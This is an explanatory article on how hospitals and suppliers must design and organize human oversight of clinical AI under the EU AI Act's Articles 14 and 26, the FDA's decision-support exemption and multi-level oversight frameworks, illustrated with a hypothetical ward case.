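Clinics can currently decide, for the most part, who has to respond when software labels a patient urgent. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will make part of that decision a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. Some duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and others on the deployer, such as the hospital that uses it. The requirements are worded generally, so the provider or deployer still has to work out how to design for each one.

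### When the European rules apply

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not in force yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone systems for certain sensitive uses, such as employment and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

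The later date applies to most AI used in patient care. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is required for the vast majority. A program that plans nurses' shifts isn't a medical device, but it might count as an employment system and have to comply eight months earlier. The rules could change again before 2028, because the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI.

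The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features meant solely for convenience or efficiency don't qualify, although Taylor Wessing notes that they can still be high-risk if their failure would endanger health. A nurse who reads a patient monitor's summary of the night's readings instead of the chart is relying on it for safety, even if its maker intended it only as a convenience. A hospital should therefore judge such features by how its staff use them.

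### Five abilities the overseer must have

The oversight rule is Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the amended text. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They also have to give overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". On a ward like Mr Lund's, the resulting design tasks might be:

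| What the overseer must be able to do | Design task |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Show how old the readings are, and warn when the score is unreliable for this patient |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Ask the nurse for her own level of concern before showing the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show what the 58% predicts, over what period and from which readings |
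| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Make it as quick to disagree as to agree |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Decide who watches the patients while the system is off |

Listing limitations in the manual may not be enough to cover the first ability, because a nurse looking after a patient with a spinal cord injury needs the warning next to that patient's score.

The requirement about automation bias is the weakest of the five. It concerns awareness of the tendency, but flawed advice still influenced the doctors in Pakistan after they had been trained. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also discuss how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but can't easily tell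 whether it changes how anyone thinks.

To interpret an output, the nurse has to know what it predicts. A 58% risk of death within a day and a 58% risk of needing closer observation would justify very different phone calls to the doctor on duty, who needs to know which risk the nurse means.

Article 14's right to override applies in any situation, but the article sets no limit on how long an override may take or how much paperwork it may involve. Some American nurses report having to complete extra documentation when they don't follow a system's advice. The right to "reverse" an output also has a practical limit, since nobody can take back a dose that has reached the bloodstream. For a drug infusion, the design therefore has to give the nurse time to object before the pump acts.

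Article 14 mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For devices that control treatment, choosing that state is the same problem as choosing the fallback mode in the FDA's closed-loop guidance. Turning off an early warning system can also be unsafe, even though the system gives no drugs. If nurses have come to visit quiet patients less often since the hospital bought it, turning it off leaves those patients with less attention than they had before. A safe stop would include telling the staff and returning to more frequent observations.

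The Act requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a hospital may let software act under supervision rather than have a person approve each action. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but there is no equivalent rule for a dangerous drug dose.

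Article 14 also concerns control over the software, which is only part of what a practitioner needs. Mr Lund's night nurse could have had all five abilities and still waited an hour for a doctor, because the nurse wasn't allowed to prescribe antibiotics.

### What the hospital has to provide

Under Article 14, a provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the hospital to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the Omnibus left this wording unchanged.

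Competence on a ward should include knowing the patients as well as the software, and training has to cover what to do when the software fails. The Omnibus weakened a more general duty. Organizations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter wording still applies to the people who oversee high-risk systems.

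Someone on every shift has to have the authority to disregard the software, switch it off or call the rapid response team without asking anyone. A rota could name that person. If only a daytime manager has this authority, the hospital has no one who can use it at night.

Article 26 doesn't define "support", which could mean time, a colleague to consult or someone to cover the overseer's other patients. It also leaves the hospital free to organize its own resources. A hospital could therefore make a nurse with eight patients the official overseer, and the Act sets no staffing ratio that this would breach.

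Other parts of Article 26 create work away from the bedside:

- The hospital must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. Someone has to be able to make that decision on a Saturday night.
- Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Whether this covers readings that are two hours old is open to argument.
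- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. An override log would be more useful if it also recorded what the nurse saw on the screen at the time.
- It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

The paper *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a study for the EU in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for these obligations. The postponement gives the rest more time to prepare, but meanwhile patients are treated with systems that the high-risk rules don't yet cover.

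### When American software escapes device regulation

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Congress set the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on applying it in January 2026. Decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
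- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that advises against penicillin and shows the recorded allergy and the relevant guideline could meet all four. A doctor can read both in a few seconds and decide whether she agrees with the advice.

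The FDA generally still regulates time-critical alerts as medical devices. A clinician who has to act immediately has little chance to review the basis for an alert first, and the FDA considers automation bias more likely when people are in a hurry. An alert about possible sepsis, like the one about Mr Lund, would probably count as a device for this reason.

The fourth condition depends on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, which is easier to establish than whether she will. The dermatologists who used CORA could see its sources and were still sometimes misled. A hospital that buys exempt software should test whether its staff notice planted errors, because the FDA won't have reviewed the product as a device.

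FDA clearance doesn't prove that a device helps patients either. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared through early December 2025, which found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Makers usually obtain clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which doesn't require independent evidence that the new device is safe and effective.

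Australia has a similar exemption. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* reports that an AI scribe with decision-support features can avoid registration only if it shows how it generated a recommendation and doesn't analyse information from another medical device. Such exemptions give suppliers a commercial reason to show their software's reasoning, but they don't ensure that a busy doctor can follow it.

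### Oversight away from the bedside

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as a repeated process in which people at several levels monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Several levels are needed because a nurse can notice that one score is wrong but can't see a pattern across the hospital.

Their medical example is software that reads head scans for bleeding. A radiologist spots a wrong result, judges it dangerous and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer, who is responsible for the safety of the hospital's software, looks for patterns in such errors. A governance committee can restrict the software to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the supplier. The same process on Mr Lund's ward might look like this:

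| Step | Day nurse | Safety officer | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Feels clammy skin and sees a score of 6% | Counts alerts, overrides and missed cases on all wards | Reads the officer's monthly report |
| Assess risk | Realizes that the readings are two hours old | Finds that many missed patients had old readings | Considers which wards have too few staff for frequent observations |
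| Decide | Disregards the score | Asks for a display of each reading's age | Limits the system to wards that can keep readings current |
| Intervene | Takes new readings and calls a doctor | Sends the request and the evidence to the supplier | Suspends it elsewhere or pays for more staff |

The safety officer's numbers matter because staff on a single ward may not notice a serious decline in the software's performance. The invented ward in the earlier false-alert example had 200 deteriorating patients a year, or about 17 a month, and its software missed 30% of them. If an update raised that to 40%, the ward would have about seven missed cases a month instead of five, and nurses probably wouldn't notice. Across ten such wards, missed cases would rise from about 50 to 67 a month, an increase that would rarely happen by chance.

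Someone first has to identify the missed cases, which takes time. *Validation is not enough* notes that confirmed sepsis diagnoses typically become available only days or weeks later. Meanwhile, a safety officer can watch for signs that don't depend on a diagnosis, such as missing data, a change in how often alerts fire, or slower responses from staff. These signs show that something has changed, but not whether patients are worse off.

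The committee has most of its influence before the software goes live. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the committee approve the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the measures to monitor and the procedure for updates. It also recommends that the hospital name a clinical service owner. The hospital should also keep its own record of which version it is running, since an update can invalidate the assumptions behind the original approval.

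Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. A hospital could easily have the same problem with a nurse and a remote screener. These examples show only that the template can reveal gaps on paper. Nobody has yet shown that hospitals with a completed template harm fewer patients.

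It is also unclear how many hospitals have any such process. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, but the finding doesn't support so strong a claim. A safety committee may exist even if a study doesn't mention it, and 12 studies are a small sample. His article also doesn't identify the review, so readers can't easily check what counted as "formal". Penda's coaching and tracking of red warnings is one example of organized attention after launch. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes more cautiously that such governance is incompletely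 specified, unevenly applied and supported by too little evidence from routine care.

### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight rules worry about a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest an automated system's failure can absorb the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that clinicians and patients could both become scapegoats when software fails in ways they can't understand.

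The structure of Article 14 partly supports the critics, because the human overseer is meant to catch the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), those requirements include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity.

If Mr Lund had died, an investigator could have blamed the night nurse for not calling the rapid response team sooner, even though calling them would have meant bypassing the doctor.

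Under an Australian government guide described in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, clinicians remain ultimately responsible for confirming that the records they will act on are accurate and complete. With an AI-drafted note, this includes noticing anything the draft left out.

Defenders of the AI Act can argue that it doesn't leave everything to the clinician, because makers must design systems that people can oversee and hospitals must give overseers authority and support. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues explain that the responsible party, such as the provider or deployer, pays the fine. A nurse whose hospital denied her the authority to intervene could cite Article 26 in her defence.

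This is a good answer to the claim that the Act regulates only the person at the bedside, but it doesn't settle who is to blame when a patient is harmed. That also depends on liability law and professional discipline, which the fines don't replace. In Britain, a national commission on AI in healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group thought the current legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. Respondents also wanted to keep human oversight, but the findings don't specify how a clinician should override software or escalate a case. The Royal College of Physicians' rule that a professional's concern overrides the score is more useful to a designer.

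Gaube and colleagues' conditions for intervention suggest a practical test. Before a hospital names an overseer, it can write down what that person will be able to see, what they may do without permission, and who will look after their other patients while they intervene. If it can't specify all three, it should change the arrangement before making that person responsible for the system.
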